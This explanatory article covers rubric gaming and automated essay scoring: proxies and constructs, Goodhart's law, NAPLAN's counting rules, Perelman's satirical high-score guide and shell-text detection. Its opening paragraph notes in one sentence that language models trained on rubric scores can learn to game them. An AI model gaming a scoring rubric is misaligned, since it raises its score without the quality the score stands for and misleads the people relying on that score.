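# Gaming of scoring rubrics and automated essay scoring

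## Scoring criteria, the quality they stand for, and what counts as gaming

Gaming a scoring rubric means raising an essay's score without improving the quality the score stands for. The scorer may be a teacher using written criteria or a scoring engine, which is software that scores essays and is usually fitted to the scores human raters gave earlier ones. Writers can game either one without meaning to deceive. A student who adds a third example because the criteria mention three can gain a point even if the argument is no better. Developers who train language models on rubric scores now face the same problem.

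### Rubrics and holistic scores

*Guiding Learning And Assessment Through Rubrics* (2021) defines a rubric as having three parts: criteria such as organisation, a description of good and poor work on each criterion, and a scale of numbers or of labels such as "novice" and "proficient". A bare list of what an assignment should contain is only a checklist. The difference matters for gaming because a writer can satisfy a checklist just by including the listed items.

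An analytic rubric rates several named criteria separately and combines the ratings, while a holistic score is a single rating of the whole piece. A University of Baltimore teaching guide makes the same distinction, and Stanford's *Rubric Design* notes "much debate" between the two approaches. Analytic ratings show students where they gained or lost points. A holistic rater can credit a quality that nobody thought to list, or mark an essay down for having nothing to say, but the student learns less from the score. A well-known example of holistic scoring is the essay section of the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate study. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, quotes a description from the test's maker, Educational Testing Service (ETS), which says that trained raters judged overall quality on a six-point scale and that ETS averaged the human score with that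 of its scoring engine, e-rater, whenever the two closely agreed.

Here is a short analytic rubric for a persuasive essay, invented for illustration. Totals run from 4 to 12.

| Criterion | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position | Takes no position | Takes a position later in the essay | Takes a position in the opening paragraph |
| Evidence | Gives no examples | Gives one or two examples | Gives three or more examples |
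| Opposing view | Mentions none | Mentions one | Mentions one and responds to it |
| Linking words | Uses few or none | Uses them in some paragraphs | Uses them in every paragraph |

This example is cruder than most rubrics that researchers write about. In *Appropriate Criteria*, Brookhart (2018) reviewed studies of rubrics in higher education and found that 7 of 51 rubrics counted occurrences or used rating-scale language instead of describing quality. She expected such rubrics to be more useful for grading than for learning. Her count covers only rubrics from published studies, so the problem may be more common among rubrics in everyday use.

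### Constructs and proxies

The quality a test is supposed to measure is called its construct. For the specimen rubric, the construct is the ability to argue in writing. Nobody can measure that ability directly, so a scorer counts something that tends to go with it, called a proxy.

Ellis Page developed the first essay-scoring program in the 1960s. In a 1966 article that Perelman quotes, he called the quality of interest a "trin", for intrinsic, and its measurable stand-in a "prox", for approximation. His example was diction. A student with better diction will probably use rarer words. Computers of the time could not determine whether a word suited its context, but they could calculate the proportion of an essay's words missing from a list of common ones.

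The number of common words in an essay was a decent proxy. Page's *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* described a trial the following year in which at least four teachers independently judged each of 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12. The count correlated at −0.48 with their judgments of overall quality, the third-strongest relation among the thirty features he tried. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and −1 means a perfect linear relation in which one quantity falls as the other rises.) Squaring the figure gives the share of variation that the two have in common, a little under a quarter.

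The relation holds only because people ordinarily come to use uncommon words by reading a lot and caring about which word fits. Perelman, a former director of writing programs at MIT and a critic of automated scoring, compares it to a house with a library. Shelves of books on three walls suggest a well-read owner, but an interior decorator can buy books by the foot. A student can likewise memorise a list of long, rare words. Page always distinguished proxes from trins, and he still defended his method three decades later, telling Education Week (1995) that the goal was to measure the trins but that the proxes "do a good job".

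Human raters can also score by proxy. The criterion "gives three or more examples" is a proxy for supporting claims well, and a rater who applies it literally is doing roughly what Page's program did.

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at ETS, supplied the standard terms for how a score can misrepresent its construct. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* distinguished construct underrepresentation, where a test leaves out part of the construct, from construct-irrelevant variance, where scores differ for reasons unrelated to it. He thought every assessment had both problems, and the specimen rubric certainly does. It has no criterion for whether an example supports the claim it follows, though arguing consists mostly of giving such support, and it gives linking words as much weight as evidence.

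Construct-irrelevant variance can raise or lower a score. Messick used the term construct-irrelevant difficulty for cases where something unrelated to the skill being tested lowers the score. Perelman's complaint about the GRE fits that description. He objected that candidates had 30 minutes for each essay and needed to write a lot to get a high score, so the exercise became partly a typing test. Construct-irrelevant easiness makes scores invalidly high, as when a candidate already knows the passage in a reading test. Gaming is easiness of this kind, created by the writer or the writer's teacher. It takes less effort when the criteria underrepresent the construct, because writers lose no points for neglecting what the criteria leave out.

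People disagree, though, about what is irrelevant. Messick called the matter "tricky and contentious" and gave the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. There is a similar dispute in essay scoring. According to Perelman, the researcher Deane argued in 2013 that scoring engines can legitimately measure vocabulary, accuracy and fluency, because a writer who has mastered them can give more attention to argument and audience. Perelman replies that much of the evidence on fluency came from schoolchildren writing for 12 or 15 minutes, and that keyboards and spell checkers have changed how students produce text. Even if Deane is right that fluency helps people argue, a long and fluent essay may still contain no argument.

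### Two invented essays

Suppose that two students, both invented, write about whether their city should make its buses free.

Nora starts with the last evening bus to the hospital, which mostly carries cleaners and night nurses. She reports that fares pay for a fifth of the service, and argues that a city that gave them up would cut the late buses first, so the passengers free travel is supposed to help would have to walk. She considers the reply that the city could raise a tax, and explains why the council has twice refused to. She concludes that the fares should stay only in her last paragraph. Her words are plain and she uses almost no connectives.

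Tom opens by saying that buses should be free. Firstly, free buses would help students. Secondly, they would help workers. Furthermore, they would help the environment. Some people claim that free buses cost too much; however, the benefits are greater than the costs. Therefore, buses should be free.

| Criterion | Nora | Tom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position | 2 | 3 |
| Evidence | 2 | 3 |
| Opposing view | 3 | 3 |
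| Linking words | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 12 |

Under the rubric's wording, Tom gets full marks, and his bare assertion about costs earns the same as Nora's paragraph on the tax. A rater might refuse to count his three sentences as examples, but she would be relying on her own idea of evidence, which another rater may not share.

A holistic rater would probably put Nora ahead, but writers can exploit holistic raters' habits too. Education Week reported that these raters tend to give longer essays higher scores.

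Whether Tom has gamed the rubric depends on what he would have written without it. If he would have written the same thin essay anyway, he was just lucky that the rubric favored it. If he started with a draft more like Nora's and reworked it into this one, he has gamed the rubric, even if he sincerely believed he was improving his work.

### When everyone aims at the proxy

A single essay like Tom's produces one wrong score. If the whole class learns to write like him, every essay will contain three examples, and counting them will no longer distinguish good arguers from bad ones.

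Goodhart's law is the general statement of this. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). The popular version came later, from people concerned with audit and education. Hoskin wrote in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996) that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was following Hoskin according to McIntyre (2000), gave it the form people now quote, that such a measure "ceases to be a good measure". She was discussing examination performance, according to *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in FORRT's glossary for researchers.

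Campbell's law, formulated by the American social scientist Donald Campbell in the 1970s, says that the more heavily people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it also distorts the process it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was an experiment in Texarkana, where outside contractors taught disadvantaged children for fees that depended on each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, and argued that a higher score on that test was the agreed goal. They were in effect treating the score as the construct, an equation Messick explicitly rejects. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators as long as teachers aimed at general competence, but lost that value once the scores became the goal.

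### Learning, coaching and text written for the scorer

Few people would defend the Texarkana contractors. Campbell noted that a milder practice, tutoring pupils on similar questions from other tests, was still in dispute. Most preparation for essay tests falls into this disputed category. It includes three quite different practices, which arguments about "teaching to the test" often treat as one.

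Rubric writers hope students will learn to do what each criterion describes. For example, a student reads a criterion about opposing views, looks for the best case against her own position, and revises her argument to answer it. Her score rises because her writing has improved, so this is not gaming.

Coaching raises scores more than it raises skill. A class that drills linking words may well learn something about how paragraphs connect, but it will also gain points for connections that aren't there. Perelman retells a case from Brooklyn College, where readers of placement essays found a batch of papers that repeated "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. The students had correctly learned that good essays contain connectives. Gaming is the part of the score gain that exceeds the gain in skill, even if neither the students nor their teacher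 did anything dishonest.

The most extreme form of gaming is text made only to get a high score, with no attempt to tell a reader anything. Perelman's BABEL Generator, for example, produces essays by stringing rare words into grammatical-looking nonsense.

A single score is not enough to tell these apart. Messick's account of validity suggests a way to do it, since he treats any measure as one of an open-ended set of indicators of the construct. Suppose a student goes from 8 to 11 on the specimen rubric after a month of lessons, then completes a different writing task for raters who know neither the rubric nor the lessons. If they see a comparable improvement, she has learned to argue better, whereas a small one means that most of the three points came from coaching. The check works only if the new measure does not share the old one's weakness. If the new raters are also impressed by connectives,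 they would see an improvement whether or not she had learned to argue better.

### What agreement between raters can and cannot establish

Test makers usually defend a scoring method by showing that two scorers, or a scorer and an engine, give similar scores to the same essays. A common statistic for this is the correlation, but an engine that gave every essay exactly one point more than a human rater would correlate perfectly with that rater.

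Quadratic weighted kappa catches the extra point. To compute it, take the gap between the two scores for each essay, square it, and average the squares. Next, work out the same average over every possible pairing of one scorer's marks with the other's. This is the disagreement to expect by chance, from two scorers who keep their usual spread of marks but hand them out without looking at the essays. Then

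kappa = 1 − (actual average squared gap ÷ chance average squared gap).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Because the gaps between scores are squared, a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. Suppose a human gives six essays 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and an engine gives them 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5. The average squared gap is 0.33, the average expected by chance is 4.5, and kappa is about 0.93.

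Agreement between raters matters because a score that depends on who read the essay is not much use. But designers of rubrics who want agreement are also tempted to choose criteria that are easy to count. When Page had 32 English teachers rate essays on five traits, with eight teachers rating each essay, their pooled ratings were most reliable for mechanics (0.85) and least reliable for creativity (0.72). Two raters will almost always agree on whether an essay has "three or more examples", which is also the criterion Tom met with the least effort.

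Agreement is even weaker evidence of how a scorer will perform when writers set out to exploit it. Page compared his program with four human judges on 138 essays that had not been used to set its weights. He listed the correlation between each pair of the five judges without marking which judge was the program. The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and he concluded that for practical purposes nobody could tell the five apart. Yet the program's thirty features were measures such as average word length and the number of commas, and Page acknowledged that his programs largely ignored order and sequence. Shuffling the sentences within each paragraph of an essay would have left nearly all of those features unchanged. The comparison could not reveal this weakness because the pupils had written their sentences in a sensible order.

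Even when an exploiting essay is in the sample, kappa barely changes. For example, a human and an engine might each score 1,000 essays on a six-point scale, both with a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and agree with a kappa of 0.75. Adding one nonsense essay that the human marks 1 and the engine marks 6, the largest error the scale allows, would lower kappa only to about 0.74. To find out how an engine scores such essays, someone has to write them deliberately and submit them.

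## Teaching to the rubric

Hardly any students set out to write nonsense for a marker, and most learn what a rubric rewards from a teacher who wants them to do well. The rubric comes to shape their writing in four steps: an examining body publishes a criterion, teachers turn it into a feature that students can see on the page, students practise it, and markers give credit for it.

The specimen rubric's criterion on opposing views gives three points for mentioning one and responding to it. Finding the best case against one's own position is hard, and a teacher with thirty students may have two weeks before the test, but she can teach them in one lesson to write a sentence beginning "Some people claim" and another beginning "However". Her students practise until they can write both on any topic. A marker could still refuse credit for an empty response, but she has to agree with the other markers,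 and they can all see that both sentences are there.

### Evidence from classrooms

Writing to a rubric became a familiar idea in the United States when schools began testing writing by having students write instead of answer multiple-choice questions about grammar. Mabry (1999), in *Writing to the Rubric*, argued that the new tests were still shaped by practices from the old ones. Standardised scoring made markers more consistent and let officials compare and rank schools, but she thought it also standardised the writing. The education writer Alfie Kohn later cited her as observing that students who complied with the rubric tended to score higher while producing "vacuous" work. Her paper was an argument, though, with no comparison group to show how often this happened.

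For *The Testing Trap*, Hillocks (2002) interviewed more than 300 teachers and administrators about state writing tests in Illinois, Kentucky, New York, Oregon and Texas. According to *Testing the Tests*, a review of the book, choosing states with widely different tests revealed how each test shaped the local idea of good writing. Hillocks told Education Week (2001) that in certain states "because of the assessment, teachers teach formulaically", and named the five-paragraph essay as the formula. He thought better of Kentucky, where students submitted a portfolio of work written with something closer to a real audience and purpose.

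Hillocks concluded that most existing tests harmed the teaching of writing but that some encouraged good writing. His interviews are good evidence of what teachers believed they were doing in response to a test, but weaker evidence about the students, since he did not measure the same students' writing with and without a test. Some teachers would presumably have taught a formula even without a test. Hillocks thought that a test could ensure that schools taught something but not that they taught it well, and that teachers needed chances to learn better methods.

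The same pattern appeared among older students in England, who often had no timed essay to drill for. Torrance (2007), in *Assessment as learning*, reported on a study of assessment in post-compulsory education and training, covering academic courses and vocational and workplace qualifications. Learners knew the criteria in detail. Tutors commented on their drafts and told them what was missing for a higher grade, and the learners added it. Torrance accepted that this helped more people succeed, but he worried that it took the challenge out of learning and replaced learning with what he called "criteria compliance". Good teachers also do much of what he described when they help someone revise. A pass rate doesn't measure whether a learner who added a missing paragraph on a tutor's advice could have written it unprompted the next year.

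### What Australia's NAPLAN markers count

NAPLAN is the national test of literacy and numeracy that Australian students take in Years 3, 5, 7 and 9. In the writing part, they have 40 minutes to plan, write and edit a piece on a single topic. The Australian Curriculum, Assessment and Reporting Authority (ACARA), which runs the test, publishes the markers' instructions, so any teacher can read them. Under ACARA's *Writing marking guide* (2025), a persuasive piece can earn up to 48 marks across ten criteria. The last column below gives examples of rules that involve counting.

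| Criterion | Maximum | Countable rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audience | 6 | None |
| Text structure | 4 | Two clearly identifiable parts earn 2 |
| Ideas | 5 | Four or more relevant but undeveloped ideas earn 3 |
| Persuasive devices | 4 | Three or more instances, of at least two types, earn 2 |
| Vocabulary | 5 | Four or more precise words or phrases earn 3 |
| Cohesion | 4 | None |
| Paragraphing | 3 | One correct paragraph break can earn 1 |
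| Sentence structure | 6 | 3 marks need about 80% of simple and compound sentences correct |
| Punctuation | 5 | 3 marks usually need about 80% of sentences correctly punctuated |
| Spelling | 6 | 6 marks need at least 10 "difficult" words and some "challenging" ones, or at least 15 "difficult" words if there are no "challenging" ones |

ACARA tells markers to do more than count. They must base each score on a general description of the skill level and give equal weight to nineteen annotated sample scripts. On most criteria, counting also stops determining the score about halfway up the scale. For vocabulary, four precise words can earn 3 of the 5 marks, but the fourth requires sustained use of words that improve the meaning.

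Below that point, though, markers can give credit for ineffective features. In one of the sample scripts, a young child argues that it is cruel to keep animals in cages. The annotation lists several persuasive devices, including an appeal to emotion and a question to the reader, with the comment that "they are not successful". The script still gets 2 of the 4 marks for persuasive devices.

Spelling is the only criterion in which counting still determines the highest scores. ACARA classes words as simple, common, difficult or challenging. "Habitat" and "community" are difficult, while "responsibility" and "lieutenant" are challenging. A student who writes a page about zoos in simple and common words and spells every one correctly gets 3 out of 6. Two correctly spelled difficult words would raise her score to 4, ten would raise it to 5, and fifteen would raise it to 6. Only the second, tenth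 and fifteenth difficult words therefore add a mark.

This rule is sensible because, if markers looked only for mistakes, a weak speller could do well by avoiding hard words, and the score would be a poor measure of his spelling. Counting difficult words removes the reward for avoiding them, but it also rewards long words that the argument does not need. The same words can also help with vocabulary, since "habitat" appears among both the difficult words for spelling and the examples of precise vocabulary.

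The share of marks that depends on technique is partly determined by how the criteria are classified. The Australian Council for Educational Research (ACER) reviewed the rubric for ACARA in *WAR* (2020). It classed 15 of the 47 marks for stories as composition, meaning audience, ideas, and character and setting, and the other 32 as more technical skills. If persuasive devices count as composition, the split for persuasive writing is nearly the same, 15 to 33. But Humphry (2020), in *Review of the NAPLAN marking rubrics for Narrative and Persuasive Writing*, counted text structure and vocabulary among a writer's "authorial choices", which then carry 24 of the 48 marks for persuasive writing.

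### Perelman's guide to a high score

Perelman, the critic of machine scoring quoted earlier, became involved with NAPLAN through a dispute over ACARA's plan to have a scoring engine mark the writing test. *NAPLAN online automated scoring research program* (2018) found that the engine was as consistent with human markers as two independent sets of human markers were with each other, and described automated scoring as "resilient to attempts to manipulate marking". In September 2017 ministers supported in principle having both a computer and a person mark every script written online the following year. iTnews' *Govts dump NAPLAN robo marking plans* reports that a senior human marker would have settled any differences.

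The New South Wales Teachers Federation, a union, asked Perelman for a response. According to The Armidale Express' *Marking NAPLAN with robots danger to learning* (2017), he wrote that it would be "extremely foolish" to introduce machine marking, even alongside a human marker, before researchers had completed further critical studies. The Border Mail's *Preposterous* (2017) quotes the state's education minister calling the plan a "direct attack on the teaching profession". The Educator's *NAPLAN ‘robot-marking’ plan scrapped* reported that the council of education ministers dropped the plan that December and left any change to depend on further research. New Zealand's qualifications authority, however, now uses AI to mark a national writing test, according to a teachers' union paper described in Otago Daily Times' *'AI should assist teachers, not replace them'*.

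Perelman recounts in *Reports and media coverage* that the union then commissioned a second report from him, this time on the writing task itself. It came with a satirical guide to getting a top score, which the union reprinted in *NAPLAN fosters bad writing* (2018). He told students to memorise the difficult and challenging words and sprinkle them through the paper, without worrying much about meaning, and to avoid any word they could not spell. They should repeat the wording of the task, address the reader as "you", ask questions, and start sentences with "Moreover" or "However". Every noun should have at least one adjective. For a story, they could borrow the plot of a film, because markers had instructions to ignore any resemblance. Last, he advised them never to write like this outside a test.

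Perelman inferred the guide from the marking rules and did not report a trial in which students followed it. Under the 2025 rules, the spelling advice could earn all 6 marks if the student made almost no mistakes. Questions to the reader and phrases such as "I believe that" would probably earn 2 of the 4 marks for persuasive devices, but a third mark requires devices that actually persuade. The advice therefore looks more reliable for getting a middling score, with full marks for spelling, than a top score, though that could still be a large gain for a weak student.

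His report also compared NAPLAN with six other tests in English-speaking countries. The tests that scored several traits separately used far fewer than NAPLAN's ten, generally on the same or similar scales. He estimated that a marker had about six minutes per script. If reading takes 90 seconds, 27 seconds remain for each of the ten scores, and he found it inconceivable that anyone could make ten independent judgments at that speed. The timing is his own rough guess, but a later analysis of real scores supports his conclusion.

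### What the official reviews found

Humphry used trial scripts that two people had marked. He compared how often a pair of scores occurred when one marker gave both and when each marker gave one. A score of 6 for audience together with 5 for ideas was 1.9 times as common when both came from the same marker. If markers judged each criterion separately, the two rates should be about equal. Humphry did not claim to know the cause, but he thought it likely that markers who were short of time and had too much to keep in mind fell back on an overall impression.

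A marker's overall impression offers some protection against gaming, because a marker who finds an essay empty may mark it down on several criteria at once. However, Humphry found this effect mostly among audience, ideas, text structure, persuasive devices and cohesion. Scores for punctuation and paragraphing were more independent, and spelling was fairly independent except that it moved with vocabulary. A memorised word list would therefore tend to raise scores on the criteria least affected by the marker's opinion of the argument.

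He also reported what experienced markers thought important when they compared scripts in pairs (comparative judgment). For scripts at about the Year 7 average and above, they seldom regarded punctuation, spelling or paragraphing as essential to the decision, though these three criteria carry 14 of the 48 marks. Nevertheless, the ranking from these comparisons correlated very highly with the ranking from the rubric. This counts in NAPLAN's favour, because it means the odd weighting does not badly distort rankings in ordinary use. It is weaker evidence about how much an individual student could gain by studying the word list.

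ACER described the writing test as already strong but shared several of Perelman's concerns. Its reviewers worried that counting rules could lead markers to value the number of devices over skill in using them. A student who used one or two sophisticated devices well might miss a mark that went to someone with three crude ones. The reviewers also pointed out that counting can slow marking, because markers stop to decide whether a doubtful example qualifies. They had no objection to teaching to a test that represents good writing well, but thought a narrow one was likely to do damage. On the positive side, they cited a 2019 study by Wyatt-Smith and Jackson in which educators said NAPLAN had focused schools' attention on writing and led to more training for teachers.

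A third review, commissioned by three states and the Australian Capital Territory, was harsher. It found that the test had led to formulaic writing by students and, in some schools, to "formulaic teaching of writing" (quoted in School News). The reviewers wanted to replace NAPLAN altogether, according to the Queensland Government's *Expert review suggests NAPLAN be replaced* (2020). The Australian Parents Council's *Independent NAPLAN review recommends whole new test* lists discouraging formulaic work among the proposed replacement's aims.

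Humphry had recommended that NAPLAN use fewer criteria and no rules based on frequency, yet the 2025 guide has ten criteria and still requires markers to look for ten difficult words. This may be partly because changing the rubric makes it harder to compare results from year to year. Complaints continue, and after a computer failure disrupted the 2026 test, the association of government primary principals called for an end to the writing component, according to Head Topics' *Eastern‑state students sat NAPLAN writing test twice after platform crash*.

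### England's requirement to show every feature

A student who lacks one feature on the NAPLAN rubric loses a mark or two. England tried a stricter rule in 2016, when the government's Standards and Testing Agency introduced an interim framework for assessing the writing of 11-year-olds. Schools Week's *AI questions to be trialled in SATs moderator tests* explains that teachers judge this writing from work done over the year, and that local authorities must check 25 per cent of papers from state-funded schools. The interim framework had three standards, each defined by a list of statements. To place a pupil at a standard, a teacher needed evidence that the pupil consistently met every statement in it.

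The list for the expected standard included creating atmosphere, conveying character through dialogue, passive verbs, modal verbs (such as "might" and "should"), and some correct use of semi-colons, dashes, colons and hyphens. Teachers called the rule "secure fit", in contrast to the earlier "best fit" system, which let strengths make up for weaknesses.

Secure fit, which requires a pupil to meet every criterion, changes which features are worth teaching. If a pupil writes vivid stories but never uses a semi-colon, adding a few might move her up when improving the stories would not, so her teacher has a reason to set a task that calls for them. A pupil with dyslexia could write well and still miss the standard because of spelling alone. But much of the rule's appeal was that two teachers are more likely to agree on whether a semi-colon is present than on whether a story is good overall.

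The House of Commons Education Committee took evidence on the system in 2017 and was not persuaded that concentrating on particular grammatical techniques improved the overall quality of writing. Later that year the government published a revised framework for 2017–18 that put more emphasis on composition. Pupils still had to meet the statements in general, but teachers could now use discretion when a particular weakness would prevent an accurate judgment of a pupil's writing as a whole. Humphry later gave similar advice in Australia, warning that requiring every listed feature was likely to push scores too low because students' strengths and weaknesses can reasonably balance out.

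England made the change in response to complaints and expert opinion. Nobody had randomly assigned schools to secure fit or best fit and then compared their pupils' writing, so the size of the harm is unknown.

### A medical checklist that marked experts down

The clearest measurement of what a checklist can miss comes from medical exams in which candidates interview people trained to play patients. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges et al., 1999) tested 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 experienced family doctors. Each conducted two 15-minute interviews. An examiner filled in a yes-or-no checklist of what the candidate had covered and also rated the interview overall.

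The experienced doctors did best on the global ratings and worst on the checklist, and both differences were statistically significant. This may be because experts recognise a likely problem early and ask a few questions to confirm it, while beginners work through everything they have memorised. The checklist gave credit for each question, including the ones an expert had good reason to skip.

The sample was small, and the experienced doctors diagnosed no more accurately than the other groups, so the claim that they performed better depends on the global ratings and on their experience. Examiners could also see whom they were rating, and an older doctor's assured manner might have impressed them. Even so, a checklist that measured growing clinical skill should not have ranked the groups in reverse order of experience.

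This could happen without any of the 42 participants gaming the checklist. But students who train for such a checklist will learn to ask every question on it, and so will interview more like beginners. Similarly, a skilled writer leaves out the connective when the link between two sentences is obvious, and Nora scored 1 for linking words.

### The case against preset criteria

In *The Trouble with Rubrics*, Kohn (2006) objected to rubrics altogether. He argued that they make personal judgments look objective, and that an essay can score highly on a list of criteria without being good, because quality is more than the sum of the parts. His other main argument drew on research in which students who focused on their performance became less interested in the work and thought about it more superficially. On that view, a well-designed rubric might do more harm than a bad one, since it gives students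 more detail about their performance to worry about. He also quoted a Michigan teacher whose students seemed unable to work unless someone spelled out every requirement with a point value.

In *Scoring Rubrics and the Material Conditions of Our Relations with Students*, Martins quotes Broad's view that rubrics had come to conflict with the ethical and teaching commitments of writing teachers. An English teacher in Education Week (2019) found the idea of grading Beethoven's Ninth Symphony with a rubric laughable. Most school essays are not meant to be works of art, though, and a student who can't yet organise a paragraph may need to be told so.

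The Australian researcher Royce Sadler made a more careful case, and he did not oppose criteria in general. His *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems* (1989) set out a theory of feedback for work that teachers judge on several criteria at once. In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009), he objected to fixing the list of criteria in advance.

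Sadler began with a problem that many markers will recognise. A piece of work strikes them as excellent but scores only moderately on the criteria, or it strikes them as mediocre but does well on every criterion. Adding the missing quality to the list does not solve this, because the next anomalous piece will be good or bad for some other reason, and a workable rubric can include only a few of the many qualities that could matter in an essay. Adjusting the weights does not solve it either, because the criteria overlap and affect one another. And once a teacher has promised to mark by the list, it seems unfair to act on something important that she notices outside it. Sadler wanted students to practise judging whole pieces of work, as their teachers do, and to bring in criteria as they became relevant to explaining a judgment.

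Sadler's argument fits Tom and Nora well. A fifth criterion asking whether each example supports its claim would put Nora ahead, but next year's students would learn to write "This example shows that". His alternative also has a drawback, because students who don't know what the marker wants have to guess, and those with experienced teachers or well-educated parents will guess better. Perelman made a related point when he said that publishing his cynical advice made access to high scores more democratic.

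### The reply, and what the effect sizes measure

Jönsson and Prins, in *Transparency in Assessment*, note research suggesting that explicit criteria can improve students' performance, reduce their anxiety and help them manage their own learning. Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, examined the evidence behind published objections and found that critics often relied on anecdote or personal experience. Many also had in mind a scoring guide for high-stakes tests and gave little attention to classrooms where students discuss the criteria and use them to revise drafts.

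This is a fair reply to much of Kohn's article, but it works less well against Hillocks, who conducted several hundred interviews, or Hodges and colleagues, who had measurements. The distinction between tests and classrooms is useful, but teachers preparing students for NAPLAN often bring the test's criteria into class.

Panadero, Jonsson and two colleagues followed this with a 2023 meta-analysis, *Effects of Rubrics on Academic Performance, Self-Regulated Learning, and Self-Efficacy*. They reported results as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Across 21 studies, after a correction for publication bias, students who used rubrics did better academically, with a g of 0.45. If scores follow a normal curve, the average student with a rubric would outscore about 67 per cent of those without one. The average improvement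 was 0.23 over five studies for self-regulated learning (how students plan and monitor their work) and 0.18 over three studies for self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to do the task). Both of these estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

An improvement of 0.45 would be worthwhile if it reflects better work. But researchers who give students a rubric often have a good reason to score the work with the same one, because it describes what they wanted students to learn. The comparison group then writes without knowing the criteria it will be scored on. If scores on the specimen rubric have a standard deviation of 2 points, an effect of 0.45 is 0.9 of a point. Nora would gain a whole point by moving her position from the last paragraph to the first, without changing her argument.

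In an older experiment, *The Effects of Instructional Rubrics on Learning to Write*, eighth-grade students wrote three essays, and only the treatment group received a rubric for each. That group scored higher on average on one of the three. In a questionnaire at the end, its members also tended to name more of the criteria used to evaluate their writing. Knowing the criteria could have helped them write a better essay, or it could have helped them include what the scorers were looking for.

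The meta-analysis does not settle which explanation is right, because it did not test whether the effect was smaller when the scorers used a different measure from the students' rubric. It did test whether the effect varied with students' age, the number of criteria, the research design and several other factors. Some of the 21 studies may well have used an independent measure. Until someone separates the two kinds of study, 0.45 is best read as the combined effect of better work and better knowledge of the scoring, in unknown proportions. The results for self-regulation and confidence are less open to this problem, since a student can't raise them by adding a missing feature to an essay, but they are also smaller and less certain.

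## Formulaic essays and memorised passages

Teachers who turn every scoring criterion into something students can practise eventually have a formula for a whole essay. In the United States this is usually the five-paragraph essay, which Hillocks cited when he criticised state writing tests. Some students memorise the sentences as well as the layout, so that only the topic changes from one essay to the next.

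### What each of the five paragraphs earns

The first paragraph of a five-paragraph essay introduces the topic, states the writer's position and usually lists three reasons for it. Each of the next three paragraphs covers one reason, opening with a connective and a topic sentence, then giving an example and linking it to the position. The fifth paragraph repeats the position and the reasons in slightly different words.

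On the specimen rubric, a student who follows the basic form gets 10 points out of 12. She gets all 3 for position by stating it in the first paragraph, 3 for evidence by giving one example in each middle paragraph, and 3 for linking words by using a connective in every paragraph. She loses 2 points because the form has no place for an opposing view, but her teacher can recover them by adding the stock "Some people claim" and "However" sentences to the fourth paragraph. The last paragraph adds almost nothing to the score or the argument. NAPLAN's counting rules for text structure and paragraphing also reward the layout itself. Tom's essay about buses has nearly all these pieces in a single paragraph.

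Defenders of the form say that it helps beginners. A 12-year-old who has never written an argument has to decide what she thinks, find reasons, put them in order and spell the words, all at once. A fixed layout settles the order and leaves her more attention for the rest, much as Deane argued that fluency does. It also teaches her that readers generally like to know an essay's main claim early. And a student who has seen few good essays gets a workable plan without having to guess what the teacher wants. This defence works even if the form isn't good writing, as long as students grow out of it.

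Critics doubt that they will as long as tests reward the form. Perelman calls it a "cognitive straightjacket" and expects machine scoring to push teachers further towards it. One problem is that the form fixes the number of reasons at three before the student has looked for any. Each step of Nora's argument depends on the one before, so she could not divide it into three separate reasons without losing the argument. To reach three, she would probably have to add a point about traffic.

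A good test of whether the essay formula is a useful stage in learning to write would give students who had learned it a task it does not suit, such as explaining why two sources disagree. If they can drop the formula, that supports the defence of teaching it. High scores on another opinion essay would not settle the question, because the formula works there too.

### The same connectives, essay after essay

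A formula can be hard to see in a single essay. Any one of the Brooklyn College placement papers that Kenneth Bruffee described in 1983 might have passed for slightly stiff writing. Readers could clearly see that the papers had been prepared only when they saw the whole batch.

Perelman cites the case to show what human readers notice and scoring engines would miss, and he thinks the engines would reward the connectives. That is plausible for an engine that scores each essay separately. But software that compares essays could find this kind of repetition much faster than a person. ETS later built such software.

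### Shell text and how ETS researchers found it

Connectives are only the smallest pieces a student can memorise. Here is an invented opening paragraph of the kind that a coaching class might teach:

> Whether cities should make buses free is one of the most widely debated questions of our time. Some people firmly oppose the idea, and their concerns deserve careful attention. Nevertheless, a closer look at the evidence shows that the advantages clearly outweigh the disadvantages. In the paragraphs that follow, I will set out the main reasons for this view and then respond to the strongest objection.

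Only five of its 66 words, "cities should make buses free", are about buses. If the student replaces them with "schools should ban mobile phones", the rest still works. The other 61 words are shell text, which is all-purpose wording that gives an essay structure and length but no content about its topic. The student uses them to announce a position, acknowledge opponents and mention evidence, but has not yet given any evidence.

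Madnani, Heilman and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying High-Level Organizational Elements in Argumentative Discourse*, describe a program that detects the "shell" of an argument, as distinct from its "meat", the specific claims and evidence. They counted as shell any wording that introduces the writer's claims, restates or evaluates an opponent's, or presents evidence. For example, "The argument states that" is shell even when the rest of the sentence is about bears in Labrador.

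One study began with 170 essays from a graduate admissions test, covering 57 topics, in which experienced scorers had marked the shell, the wording that organises an argument. The researchers listed every run of up to nine words that occurred more than once in essays on at least half the topics, and used the list to write 25 patterns. One pattern matched sentences such as "I strongly disagree with the author", with any adverb and with either "agree" or "disagree".

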